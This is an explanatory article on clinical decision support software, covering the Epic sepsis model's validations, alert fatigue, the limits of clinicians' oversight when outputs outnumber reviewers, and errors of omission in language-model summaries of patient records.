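# Clinical decision support beyond human oversight and memory: the ethical problems

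## What clinical decision support does and why it raises this problem

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information, predictions or recommendations for a decision about care. The first ones date from the 1970s. Today doctors and nurses mostly see them inside the electronic health record, where an output (anything the system gives the clinician) may be a warning about a prescription, a number beside a patient's name, a marked scan or a paragraph of text. Usually the software advises, and a clinician checks the advice and decides. This works as long as the clinician can check, but hospitals now run systems that produce more outputs, from more data, than one person can review or remember. That raises questions about what happens to clinical judgement, who is responsible for a recommendation that nobody could fully check, and which decisions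 a machine may make. Many of the hardest examples come from neurosurgery, because surgeons often have to decide quickly and cannot undo their decisions.

In the traditional design, described in *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020), the software matches an individual patient's characteristics against a store of medical knowledge and presents the result to the clinician, who combines it with their own knowledge. Systems vary greatly in how much they leave for the clinician to do. *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Bezemer, de Groot and colleagues, 2019), a discussion paper from the university hospital in Utrecht, places at one end of this range the early warning score, which a doctor merely takes into account. At the other end is the implantable defibrillator, which detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock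 without human involvement.

### The main forms

The oldest form of clinical decision support is the rule-based reminder, an if-then statement that clinicians write and a computer applies to each record. McDonald (1976), in *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man*, tested such rules. One prompted the doctor to check blood potassium if the patient was taking a diuretic (a drug that makes the kidneys pass more water).

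A risk score combines many facts about a patient into one number. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, offers a model that scores adult patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. The model updates each score every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to the company's figures, 731 hospitals were using the model's second version in August 2025.

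An image classifier assigns a scan to a category. Koryciński, Ciecierski and Niewiadomska-Szynkiewicz (2025), in *Decision Support Systems in Neurosurgery*, review several that sort brain MRI scans into three common kinds of tumour: glioma, meningioma and pituitary tumour. They point out that these programs put every glioma in a single class, but a surgeon needs to know the glioma's type and grade.

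The newest form is the language-model assistant, which a doctor might ask to condense a long record to a page before a consultation. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), a presentation by the US federal office that certifies health record software, already listed large language models such as ChatGPT as predictive decision support, in the same class as the statistical calculators that doctors use to estimate heart risk. A language model's errors can be harder to spot than a wrong number, because nothing in a summary shows that a fact has been left out.

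### How a machine learning model differs from a written rule

Written rules come from clinicians. One example from Bezemer and colleagues is an emergency care rule to consider intubating a patient who scores below 9 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness from 3 to 15. Someone chose that threshold and can defend it, and a doctor who disagrees can identify what they are disputing.

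A machine learning model is a formula whose numbers, called parameters, a computer has adjusted until its outputs fit past cases. The legal definition in ONC's *Decision support interventions* likewise covers models that "derive relationships from training data". In the most common procedure, developers collect the records of past patients and label each with what turned out to be true, such as whether the patient developed sepsis. An algorithm (a fixed method of calculation) then adjusts the parameters to bring the model's predictions closer to the labels. Finally, the developers test the model on cases they held back from training.

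The last step matters because a model can fit its past cases too well. One of the tumour classifiers in the review by Koryciński and colleagues correctly classified 98.5% of the images its developers had trained it on, but 84% of the images they had held back. Another scored 96.6% when its developers divided the data by image, and 88.5% when they divided it by patient. Dividing by image allows pictures of the same tumour to appear in both the training and test data, which makes the test easier than real practice, where every patient is new. Past cases can also mislead in cruder ways. Bezemer and colleagues point out that if developers leave death among the variables in a model meant to predict readmission to hospital, it will probably come out as the strongest predictor, which is correct but useless to a doctor.

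Models also differ from rules in their number of parameters. Epic's first sepsis model was a regression that gave each input a fixed weight and added up the results, so someone with the list of weights could have calculated a score by hand. The second version is an ensemble of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. A neural network for images commonly has millions of parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to a reason a doctor would recognise.

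Models also change. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the weights in Epic's first version were static, whereas hospitals train the second on their own patients. Their own hospital group, Mass General Brigham, trained it on about 250,000 past visits. One result is that the same score means different things in different hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in the University of Michigan's hospital and 37 in the Emory hospitals in Georgia. A score of 60 also does not mean a 60% risk.

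Self-learning models take in new data while in use, so they never reach a final version. Bezemer and colleagues warn of "algorithmic drift", in which such a model changes considerably over time without anyone deciding that it should. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in performance over their five-and-a-half-month study, but they had frozen the model for the duration, so their result is weak evidence about models that keep learning.

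### Sensitivity and positive predictive value

Two measures of such a system's accuracy are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the system flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The table applies Wong and colleagues' Michigan results to 1,000 patients, in round numbers.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
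|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

The system flags 25 of the 41 patients with sepsis, so its sensitivity is about 60%. The researchers set that figure in advance when they chose the cut-off. A lower cut-off would catch more cases but raise more false alarms. Of the 188 patients flagged, 25 have sepsis, so the positive predictive value is 13%. A nurse who answers every flag will find about seven patients without sepsis for each one with it.

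This happens mostly because sepsis is rare. The model correctly does not flag 83% of patients without sepsis, but there are so many of them that the 17% it wrongly flags outnumber the 60% of sepsis patients it correctly flags. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same model would flag 120 of them along with 136 others, and nearly half of its flags would be right. Positive predictive value therefore depends on where a model is used, so a hospital cannot assume that an advertised figure will apply to its own patients. Across the four health systems in the study, it ranged from 13% to 26%, up from 7% to 14% for Epic's first version at the same sensitivity.

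Whether an output is right can depend on how the disease is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 hospital visits and counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under one standard definition and 2,366 under another. The same flag can be correct under the first definition and a false alarm under the second, so the clinician who is supposed to catch wrong outputs does not always have a settled fact to check them against.

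### From forgetful doctors to too much data

Research on computer-aided diagnosis began in the 1960s, in the hope that programs would solve difficult cases, but for a long time they did not. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a 1987 essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, acknowledged that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians. Doctors did adopt less ambitious software, which reminded them of things they already meant to do.

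McDonald ran the trial that made the case for clinical decision support. He programmed 390 protocols from the medical literature into an outpatient clinic's record system. When a patient's record met a protocol's conditions, the computer printed a reminder on the form the doctor would use at the visit. Tang recounts in *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man* that some reminders suggested asking about a symptom or looking for a physical sign, others ordering a test, and others starting or changing a treatment. One group of residents (doctors in specialist training) received reminders for about two months while a second group worked without them, and then the groups swapped. This crossover design let McDonald compare the same doctors with and without reminders.

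Overhage, Tierney and McDonald report in *Clinical Decision Support in Ambulatory Care* that doctors took the suggested action in 51% of cases with reminders and 22% without, and that the effect disappeared quickly once the reminders stopped. So the reminders had taught the doctors nothing, and there may have been little to teach, since doctors at every level of training responded to them. According to Tang's summary, McDonald concluded that the omissions were due to human frailty, not ignorance or greed. In a later trial by the same group, with 1,491 rules, the gap was smaller, at 47% with reminders and 29% without. Both results measure what doctors did and don't show whether their patients fared better.

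Overhage and colleagues held that reminders need to be correct only about one-third of the time for physicians to keep their confidence in the system, and that physicians tolerate the bad ones because they themselves act as a filter. Doctors could filter the reminders because the rules were easy to judge. A doctor who reads that a patient on a diuretic needs a potassium test can, within seconds, confirm the drug, look for the last test and dismiss the reminder if it is silly.

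By comparison, the sepsis model's flags were right less than a third of the time at all four health systems. The comparison is rough, since a missed sepsis can kill and doctors may put up with many false alarms to avoid one. The bigger change is in what the filter has to do. Epic's second version draws on age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, drugs, procedures and earlier use of care, and it combines them four times an hour. No doctor could do this for a ward full of patients. Some systems start from data that a clinician could not have seen. Koryciński and colleagues describe radiomics, which extracts from scans features that the eye cannot easily see. Researchers have used it to predict the grade of a glioma. Sutton and colleagues note that developers increasingly build on data "otherwise unobtainable or uninterpretable by humans".

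Software built to keep clinicians from forgetting things had become something else they had to keep up with, a problem that Overhage, McDonald and colleagues partly foresaw in the late 1990s. They warned that as data and medical knowledge grew, the volume of feedback would grow too, until it overloaded the clinician and the system stopped working.

### The claim that AI exhausts oversight and memory

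The neurosurgeons Mathiesen and Broekman (2022) write in *Machine Learning and Ethics* that AI, machine learning and big data "can exhaust human oversight and memory capacity", and that this will lead to many new ethical dilemmas. In their view, the technology itself has little if any ethical status, and the dilemmas arise when it interacts with human activity. They group these dilemmas under three themes: personal integrity, justice in allocating resources, and the accountability of moral agency.

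The sepsis model raises each of these problems. It continuously processes the record of every adult in the building, which bears on patients' integrity. Each flag draws a nurse or doctor to one patient and away from another, so the cut-off affects who receives attention first, which is a matter of justice. When one of the 16 unflagged patients in the table dies, someone has to answer for the death, but it is far from clear who.

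Mathiesen and Broekman offer the claim about exhaustion as a premise, and it covers two capacities that need not be exhausted together. Oversight means checking outputs as they arrive, and memory means retaining the information relevant to the patient. McDonald's computer reduced what the doctor had to remember and added only a little checking, which was worthwhile. A system that combines more information than anyone can remember relieves memory far more, but it also leaves the doctor without the remembered information needed to check its output.

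Bezemer and colleagues start from much the same premise, that the data now available exceed the limits of human understanding, but they do not conclude that hospitals should hold back. They suggest that clinicians who want the best for their patients may even come to feel morally obliged to use methods beyond their comprehension, because refusing would leave value in the data unused. They ask clinicians to initiate and guide the building of these systems.

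Clinicians have work to do at three levels of clinical decision support. At the data level, they know that "MS" means mitral stenosis on one ward and multiple sclerosis on another, and that a glucose value depends on when the patient last ate. At the algorithm level, they recognise that an oxygen saturation of zero probably means the sensor has slipped off. At the level of decision support itself, they decide whether a risk of 0.75 should appear as an amber light, and they weigh advice to treat an elderly cancer patient against the burden of the treatment and the patient's wishes.

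This advice is sensible, and much of it would prevent real errors, but it comes from a discussion paper that tested none of it. Bezemer and colleagues admit that there is little evidence that decision support improves patients' outcomes compared with traditional clinical decisions. The few clinicians who help to build a system have months to think, while its user may be a resident at three in the morning who has never met them and is working with a model that the hospital has since retrained. Bezemer and colleagues recognize this problem too. They ask, but do not answer, what human intervention means when the professional has no insight into an opaque model, and how that professional can still justify what he or she does.

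## When there is more output than a clinician can check

Giving a clinician the final decision on every output protects patients only if the clinician can notice a wrong output and stop it. Effective oversight means supervision by a person who has the information, time, skill and authority to do both. Oversight can fail even when the clinician is competent and careful, because the system produces too much output too fast, uses too many variables, or changes after the clinician has learned how it behaves.

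### What effective oversight requires

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and set out four conditions that the supervising person must meet to do that. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see that something is going wrong and how to fix it. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which a person may lose through exhaustion or boredom. Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk.

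A nurse who gets a sepsis alert at night has causal power if she can bring a doctor to the bedside, and epistemic access if she can examine the patient and knows roughly what the alert means. She has self-control if she is awake enough to act on her own judgement. Her intentions are fitting if she wants to find out whether the patient has sepsis rather than just clear her screen. If she lacks any of these four, she has not really checked the alert.

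Oversight is nominal when a person signs off outputs without being able to judge them. This is hard to detect from the records, since a clinician's name appears beside the output whether or not they could judge it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an "illusion of human control", in which people have the responsibility for preventing harm but not the means. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, this happens in hospitals when clinicians cannot reliably detect the errors, have no time to question the outputs, or receive too many of them.

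Sterz and colleagues also treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions of moral responsibility. On their account, a clinician who could not have known that an output was wrong is not morally responsible for failing to stop it, even if he or she signed off on it. This is a problem for hospitals that rely on the signature to assign responsibility.

Their definition requires "sufficient" causal power and knowledge but deliberately leaves open how much is sufficient, since that depends on the setting. A hospital therefore cannot use it to work out whether two minutes per alert is enough. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. That is easier to test in principle, but the hospital has to count harms, including those that nobody noticed.

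Gaube and colleagues also divide the work among several people. In their example, a tool marks suspected bleeding on CT scans of the head. A radiologist or emergency doctor makes the decision about the patient, a senior radiologist audits these decisions later, and a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the tool's performance. This helps where no single person has both the time and the knowledge. It works only if they can act on one another's findings, so a safety officer who sees the tool getting worse must be able to have it corrected or switched off.

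### How volume, speed, complexity and change defeat the conditions

Having too many outputs to check weakens a clinician's self-control. At four scores an hour, Epic's sepsis model produces 96 scores per patient per day, or 2,880 a day on a ward of 30 patients. Nobody reads them all, so hospitals set a cut-off and staff see only the scores that cross it. Even these can be too many. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion among the factors that undermine both self-control and epistemic access, and a nurse who intends to check every alert may check the fortieth less carefully than the first.

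Clinicians lose causal power when they have too little time to act. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme case of an override button that works for only a split second. Slower systems can also leave too little time. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the model's correct warnings at the Emory hospitals came a median of 1.9 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and a quarter came no more than 42 minutes before. In that time someone has to see the alert, examine the patient, order antibiotics and give them.

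The more variables an output depends on, the harder it is for a clinician to understand and check. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the second version of Epic's model combines 66 inputs, which its developers chose from 900 candidates. Even with the complete formula, a doctor could not work through it at the bedside. The doctor should examine the patient instead, but a normal examination does not prove the alert wrong, because the score is a prediction about the coming hours and a patient who looks well now may still develop sepsis.

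What clinicians know about a model can go out of date when its behaviour changes after deployment. The four health systems in the 2026 study replaced the first version of the model with the second and changed nothing else in the workflow. A nurse who had learned over a year that alerts after surgery were usually false would have seen the alert in the same place, but that experience would have been with the old model. A model's behaviour can also change when nobody has modified it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in patients, clinical practice, devices and the way staff code diagnoses as causes.

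### How many errors reviewers catch

An invented example shows how these limits combine. Suppose a hospital's systems produce 2,000 outputs a day, of which 2% are wrong. Clinicians read half of the outputs and notice half of the errors in those they read. The number of errors they catch is

2,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10.

Of the 40 errors, 30 get through. The table changes one figure at a time. It assumes that a review takes one minute and that clinicians have time for 1,000 reviews a day, except in the row where they read everything.

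| Change | Errors | Caught | Missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 30 | 16.7 |
| Read every output | 40 | 20 | 20 | 33.3 |
| Notice every error in the outputs read | 40 | 20 | 20 | 16.7 |
| Halve the error rate to 1% | 20 | 5 | 15 | 16.7 |
| Halve the outputs to 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 16.7 |
| Double the outputs to 4,000 | 80 | 10 | 70 | 16.7 |

The number of outputs matters most. If the reviewers' time is fixed, they cannot read any additional outputs, so doubling the volume adds 40 errors that all go uncaught. Halving the volume reduces missed errors more than halving the error rate does, because reviewers can read everything at half the volume. Reading a larger share of the outputs helps as much as noticing a larger share of the errors in them, but neither alone can bring the missed errors below 20.

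Even in the starting case, 1,000 reviews at one minute each take 16.7 hours a day, slightly more than two eight-hour shifts. That is 100 minutes of a clinician's time for each error caught. At three minutes each, which is still short for a summary of a long record, the reviews would take 50 hours a day. At 30 seconds each, clinicians could read all 2,000 outputs in the same 16.7 hours, but if they then noticed only a quarter of the errors, they would catch 10, the same number as before.

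The more accurate a system is, the more outputs reviewers have to read to catch each error. If only 0.2% of outputs were wrong, there would be four errors a day, and the same two shifts of reading would catch one of them. Patients would be much safer than before, mostly because of the system, and review would contribute little. Reviewers would also find it harder to keep reading attentively. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks, which makes automation bias (following a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it failed to flag) more likely.

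Clinicians can catch more errors by choosing which outputs to read. If a screening tool put 32 of the 40 errors into the half that they read, they would catch 16 in the same time. Sterz and colleagues describe one such method, conformal prediction, in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability fixed in advance. If the set contains only one answer, it is used without review. If it contains several, a person chooses. For some tasks, this has made people and machines more accurate together. But nobody reads a wrong output that looks certain, so someone also has to check the screening.

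### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

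At a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. About 12% of flags were right, so staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. (The journal first printed 15 and corrected this to 8 in *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021).) The cut-off was reasonable, since it was within the range that Epic recommended, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

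The flags were even less useful than one would expect from the 12%. The model correctly flagged sepsis in 843 stays, but in 660 of these the patient received antibiotics in time. An alert could have helped most in the other 183, about one for every 38 flags, where staff had not treated the patient promptly.

Epic had reported much better results, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with the 0.63 the Michigan researchers found. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the difference came largely from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset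 of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. But a model built that way is trained to predict sepsis that clinicians have recognised, at about the time they recognise it.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that, in a later test, the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatments or tests. A doctor who orders a test because she suspects sepsis, and then sees the score rise, may take the rise as confirmation when it partly reflects her own order. The model then cannot serve as a second opinion, and its agreement with her is not evidence that it works.

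Results also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse performance in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, where the warning is particularly needed. Other evaluations of the first version were also unfavourable, including *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* by Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), which covered two county emergency departments.

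Epic released the second version in 2022. Three evaluations of it from 2026 have fairly consistent results, which can be read alongside the 2021 result for the first version.

| Evaluation | Version | Hospital visits | AUC | Sensitivity | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second, locally trained | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
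| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | Second, locally trained | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | Second, not locally trained | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The studies used different cut-offs and definitions of sepsis, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the second version is clearly better, because it finds at least about twice the share of sepsis cases and a similar or higher share of its flags are correct. It also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the 2026 multicentre study counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, so some of the model's accuracy may still come from doctors' suspicions. None of these studies tested whether the model saves lives.

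The burden on staff remains, and the last column understates it because it counts each patient once, although one patient can set off many alerts. When the multicentre study counted every alert, it found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to catch one case of sepsis arising within the next 12 hours. In a preprint covering three hospitals around Boston, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted predictions. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, probably in part because they used the model without training it on local patients. The locally trained versions scored 0.75 to 0.86 on similar measures.

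Tuttle and colleagues blame the usual method of counting. For a patient who develops sepsis, the evaluator takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores false alerts from earlier in the stay. For a patient who does not, the evaluator takes the highest score from the whole stay, and these stays are usually short. Both choices make the model look better than it is, and neither reflects how a nurse gets the alerts, one at a time and without knowing how the stay will end.

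### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the decline in clinicians' attention and response when they get too many alerts, most of them false. It damages their appropriate intentions as well as their self-control. A nurse who has answered 20 false alarms may reasonably stop expecting the next one to matter, and start treating alerts as something to get rid of.

*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, a 2016 study, describes an emergency department where false positives led clinicians to disengage from a rule-based sepsis alert. The hospital had overestimated the alert's accuracy. For the replacement, the developers chose a cut-off that would limit false alarms, although this lowered sensitivity to 76%, short of their 80% target. In effect, they accepted a few more missed cases so that staff would respond to the alerts they received. That seems right,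 since an alert can't help patients if staff ignore it.

A hospital can also mute repeat alerts for some hours after the first. In the multicentre study, researchers simulated an eight-hour mute and found that it substantially reduced the total number of alerts, though the share that were false stayed high. They recommend muting. Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same interval and found that it lowered the AUC to 0.53, little better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an alert too early, and the mute then blocks the one that would have come in time. The multicentre researchers did not report this effect, and Tuttle and colleagues used an untuned model, so a hospital would need to test muting on its own data before relying on it.

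The evidence on alert fatigue from the sepsis model is indirect. The researchers counted alerts and plausibly inferred that staff would tire of them, but did not measure how quickly or how often nurses responded as alerts accumulated.

### Oversight after launch

Even if nobody can read every output, someone could in principle monitor the system as a whole, but there is little evidence that hospitals do this routinely. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. The article is a brief news item that does not name the review, so the claim needs caution. Twelve studies is also a small sample, and a hospital may have a monitoring committee that its researchers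 had no reason to mention. The finding, if accurate, is stronger evidence of a gap in what researchers publish than of the headline's claim that clinician oversight ends at deployment.

The history of the sepsis model is stronger evidence. The Michigan validation appeared about three years after Epic released the first version, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. The first multicentre validation of the second version came more than three years after its release. Health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them on their own patients, according to that study. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results.

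Evaluation also becomes harder once a system is in use. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers then use those orders to decide who had sepsis, so an alert can be counted as correct because of the orders it prompted. The multicentre researchers acknowledge this risk, though sepsis rates at their hospitals did not change noticeably after the switch. They would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the model silently before their hospitals decided whether to use it.

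Hospitals have no settled method for monitoring a live system. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, calls for research on which measurements should trigger action, how to audit a model when confirmed diagnoses are late or few, and how to measure alert fatigue. One common suggestion is to track how often clinicians override the system's recommendations. But overrides could rise because the model has got worse or because staff have grown tired of it, and someone would have to look at individual cases to find out which.

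### Why doctors can rely on laboratory results they have not checked

A fair objection is that clinicians have never checked everything. A doctor who reads a potassium level does not repeat the measurement or inspect the analyser, and few people would call this nominal oversight. If that is acceptable, it is not obvious why relying on an unchecked risk score should be different.

The objection is right that a clinician need not check each output. Relying on the laboratory is acceptable because other people check the process. Laboratory staff regularly run samples of known concentration through the analyser, and they can hold back results when the readings are wrong. A given potassium level also means much the same from one month to the next, so doctors can learn what to do about it. A doctor who finds the result odd can often send a second sample before acting.

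The sepsis model meets these conditions poorly. For about three years, most hospitals had only the developer's claims about its accuracy, and the cutoff score needed to catch 60% of cases still differs widely between hospitals. Running the model again on the same record gives the same answer, so there is no equivalent of the second sample. These are mostly faults in how hospitals have used such models, and hospitals can correct some of them. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of work systemic oversight, in which staff study the outputs in aggregate over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system when it goes wrong.

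The invented hospital could do this with the time it already spends. Suppose its clinicians examined 100 random outputs a day for ten minutes each, instead of 1,000 for one minute each, and found every error in those 100. They would catch two errors a day instead of ten. But they would find about 14 in a week, and about 28 if the error rate doubled, a difference too large to put down to chance. The hospital would then know that something had changed and could switch the system off. Clinicians who skimmed 1,000 outputs might never have realised that this was necessary.

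But sampling does not help a patient whose output is wrong and falls outside the sample. A hospital may reasonably accept that when a doctor can repeat a test or stop a drug, but it is much harder to accept with the head CT. If the tool misses a bleed and leaves the scan at the bottom of the radiologist's list, an audit the following week may improve the tool, but the patient may already have died. Someone still needs to check outputs like this at the time, and a hospital will have enough people who can do so only if it keeps the number of these outputs small.

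## When the system holds more than a clinician can remember

The claim that AI exhausts clinicians' memory covers several kinds of forgetting, and they harm patients in different ways.

| What the clinician cannot recall | Example | Ethical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Which drugs are dangerous with a new blood thinner | She may not know enough to realise that she should look it up |
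| The patient's record | A bad reaction to an anaesthetic six years ago | The patient suffers harm from something the hospital knew |
| What the system advised, and why she followed it | The risk score on the night she sent a patient home | Nobody can explain the decision to the patient or the family |
| How to do the task unaided | Finding a growth in the bowel without marks on the screen | Patients depend on a system that can fail |

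### Medical knowledge

No doctor has ever remembered all of medicine, and a computer that can look things up is mostly a benefit. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, notes that working memory holds only about four items at once. This limits how many diagnoses a doctor can weigh under pressure, so a program that lists ten may include one she would have missed.

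It is still unclear how much a clinician needs to know herself. In a trial described by Sánchez, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those with only their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but did not test this. One trial with six cases is limited evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that doctors will use knowledge well just because it is available.

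The stored knowledge can also be wrong. Experts judged 56% of GPT-4's teaching descriptions of 184 diseases sufficient, 28% partly deficient and 16% inadequate. A doctor who had never learned about a disease could not tell how good its description was. She therefore needs to remember enough to notice implausible advice. She also needs to know by heart whatever she will have no time to look up. A neurosurgeon can look up an antibiotic dose, but has to know immediately what a newly dilated pupil means after a head injury.

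### The patient's record

A patient with a long illness may have thousands of notes, letters and test results on file, and a doctor with ten minutes cannot read them all. Software that summarises the record starts by collecting these documents. If there is too much text for the language model to process at once, the software selects the passages that look relevant, or has the model summarise the record in batches and then condense those summaries. The model writes the final summary one word or part of a word at a time, calculating what is likely to come next from the documents and the text so far. Any of these steps can lose important information, such as a note about a reaction to an anaesthetic.

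The same process can produce an invented fact, but this is easier to catch than an omission. If the summary wrongly lists a blood thinner, the doctor can look for the prescription or ask the patient. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so she has to read the record itself to find it, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. The time this takes grows with the length of the record, whereas the time needed to check for invented facts depends on the length of the summary.

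Omissions also seem to be more common than inventions. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians compare notes written by language models with transcripts of the consultations. The clinicians found that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained invented content, and that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts were left out of the notes. They rated 44% of the inventions as serious, against 17% of the omissions, but omissions were common enough that there were still more serious omissions (286) than serious inventions (84). A hospital record is much longer than a single consultation. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) studied whole hospital stays in *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*. Doctors who reviewed the summaries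 rated the physicians' and the model's about equal in overall quality, but found the model's less comprehensive.

In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can choose which documents to read. They had a system called Decision2Care predict whether patients would die, then gave three intensive care clinicians the full files of 72 patients. The files had a median of 124 records each, of which the system had read about half. In 91% of their reviews, the clinicians found no essential record that the system had left unread. This is encouraging, but the clinicians spent a median of 3.4 minutes on their own prediction and 1.2 minutes on the review, which together allow a little over two seconds per record. Many records were single laboratory values that can be read in that time, but the clinicians could still have missed some of the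 same things as the system. They were also judging which records mattered for predicting death, and an anaesthetist may need vital information from records that don't help with that prediction.

Hospitals can make fabricated statements in a summary easier to find by linking each statement to its source, but the links don't reveal omissions. A better protection against omissions is a short list of fields that the software always copies directly from the record, such as allergies, implants, blood thinners and past problems with anaesthetics. A surgeon who sees an empty "implants" field can then ask the patient about metal clips before ordering an MRI scan.

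### What the system advised and why the clinician followed it

Suppose a doctor sends a patient home, he dies of sepsis two days later, and his family asks what the hospital's software had shown. To answer, the hospital needs the version of the model that was running, the inputs as they stood at that moment, and the output on the doctor's screen. Retraining the model can change the score, and so can test results added to the record after the patient left, so the hospital has to save both the original model and its inputs. If the model is a fixed formula, the hospital can use these to recalculate a lost output. But a language model can produce different text from the same input, so the hospital has to save the text too.

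Without this evidence, reviewers depend on the doctor's memory, and she now knows how the case ended. The family cannot get a proper explanation. The hospital cannot tell whether the software or the doctor made the mistake, which makes it harder to learn from the outcome.

Decision2Care is an attempt to solve this problem. Most medical agents (programs that carry out a task in steps) produce written explanations, which may leave out the findings that determined a decision. Decision2Care keeps a log of each step instead of writing an explanation. At each step, its controller gives a decision model a multiple-choice or true-or-false question, and the model assigns a probability to every option. The controller then applies fixed rules. It takes the most probable action, and it orders a test if the probability that the test is needed is at least 0.5. The log records the question, the patient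 information available at that point, the probabilities and the rule. A reviewer can repeat the question from any step with a finding removed.

In one case, a patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after having their gallbladder removed. From the history alone, the system put the probability of an inflamed gallbladder at 0.89, although the patient no longer had a gallbladder. It put the probability of a blood clot in the lung, the correct diagnosis, at 0.05. That rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a CT scan of the chest. A doctor reviewing the case could see both the early mistake and the result that corrected it.

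Bao and colleagues ran the system on 546 past emergency admissions covering 12 diseases, and it made the correct diagnosis in 86.5%. In the test run that they audited, it was confident but wrong in four cases. They traced each error to a single imaging report, and without that report the system gave the correct diagnosis in three of the four. In one case, a radiologist had described findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (inflammation of the gallbladder), and the system took this as the diagnosis, but the patient had pancreatitis.

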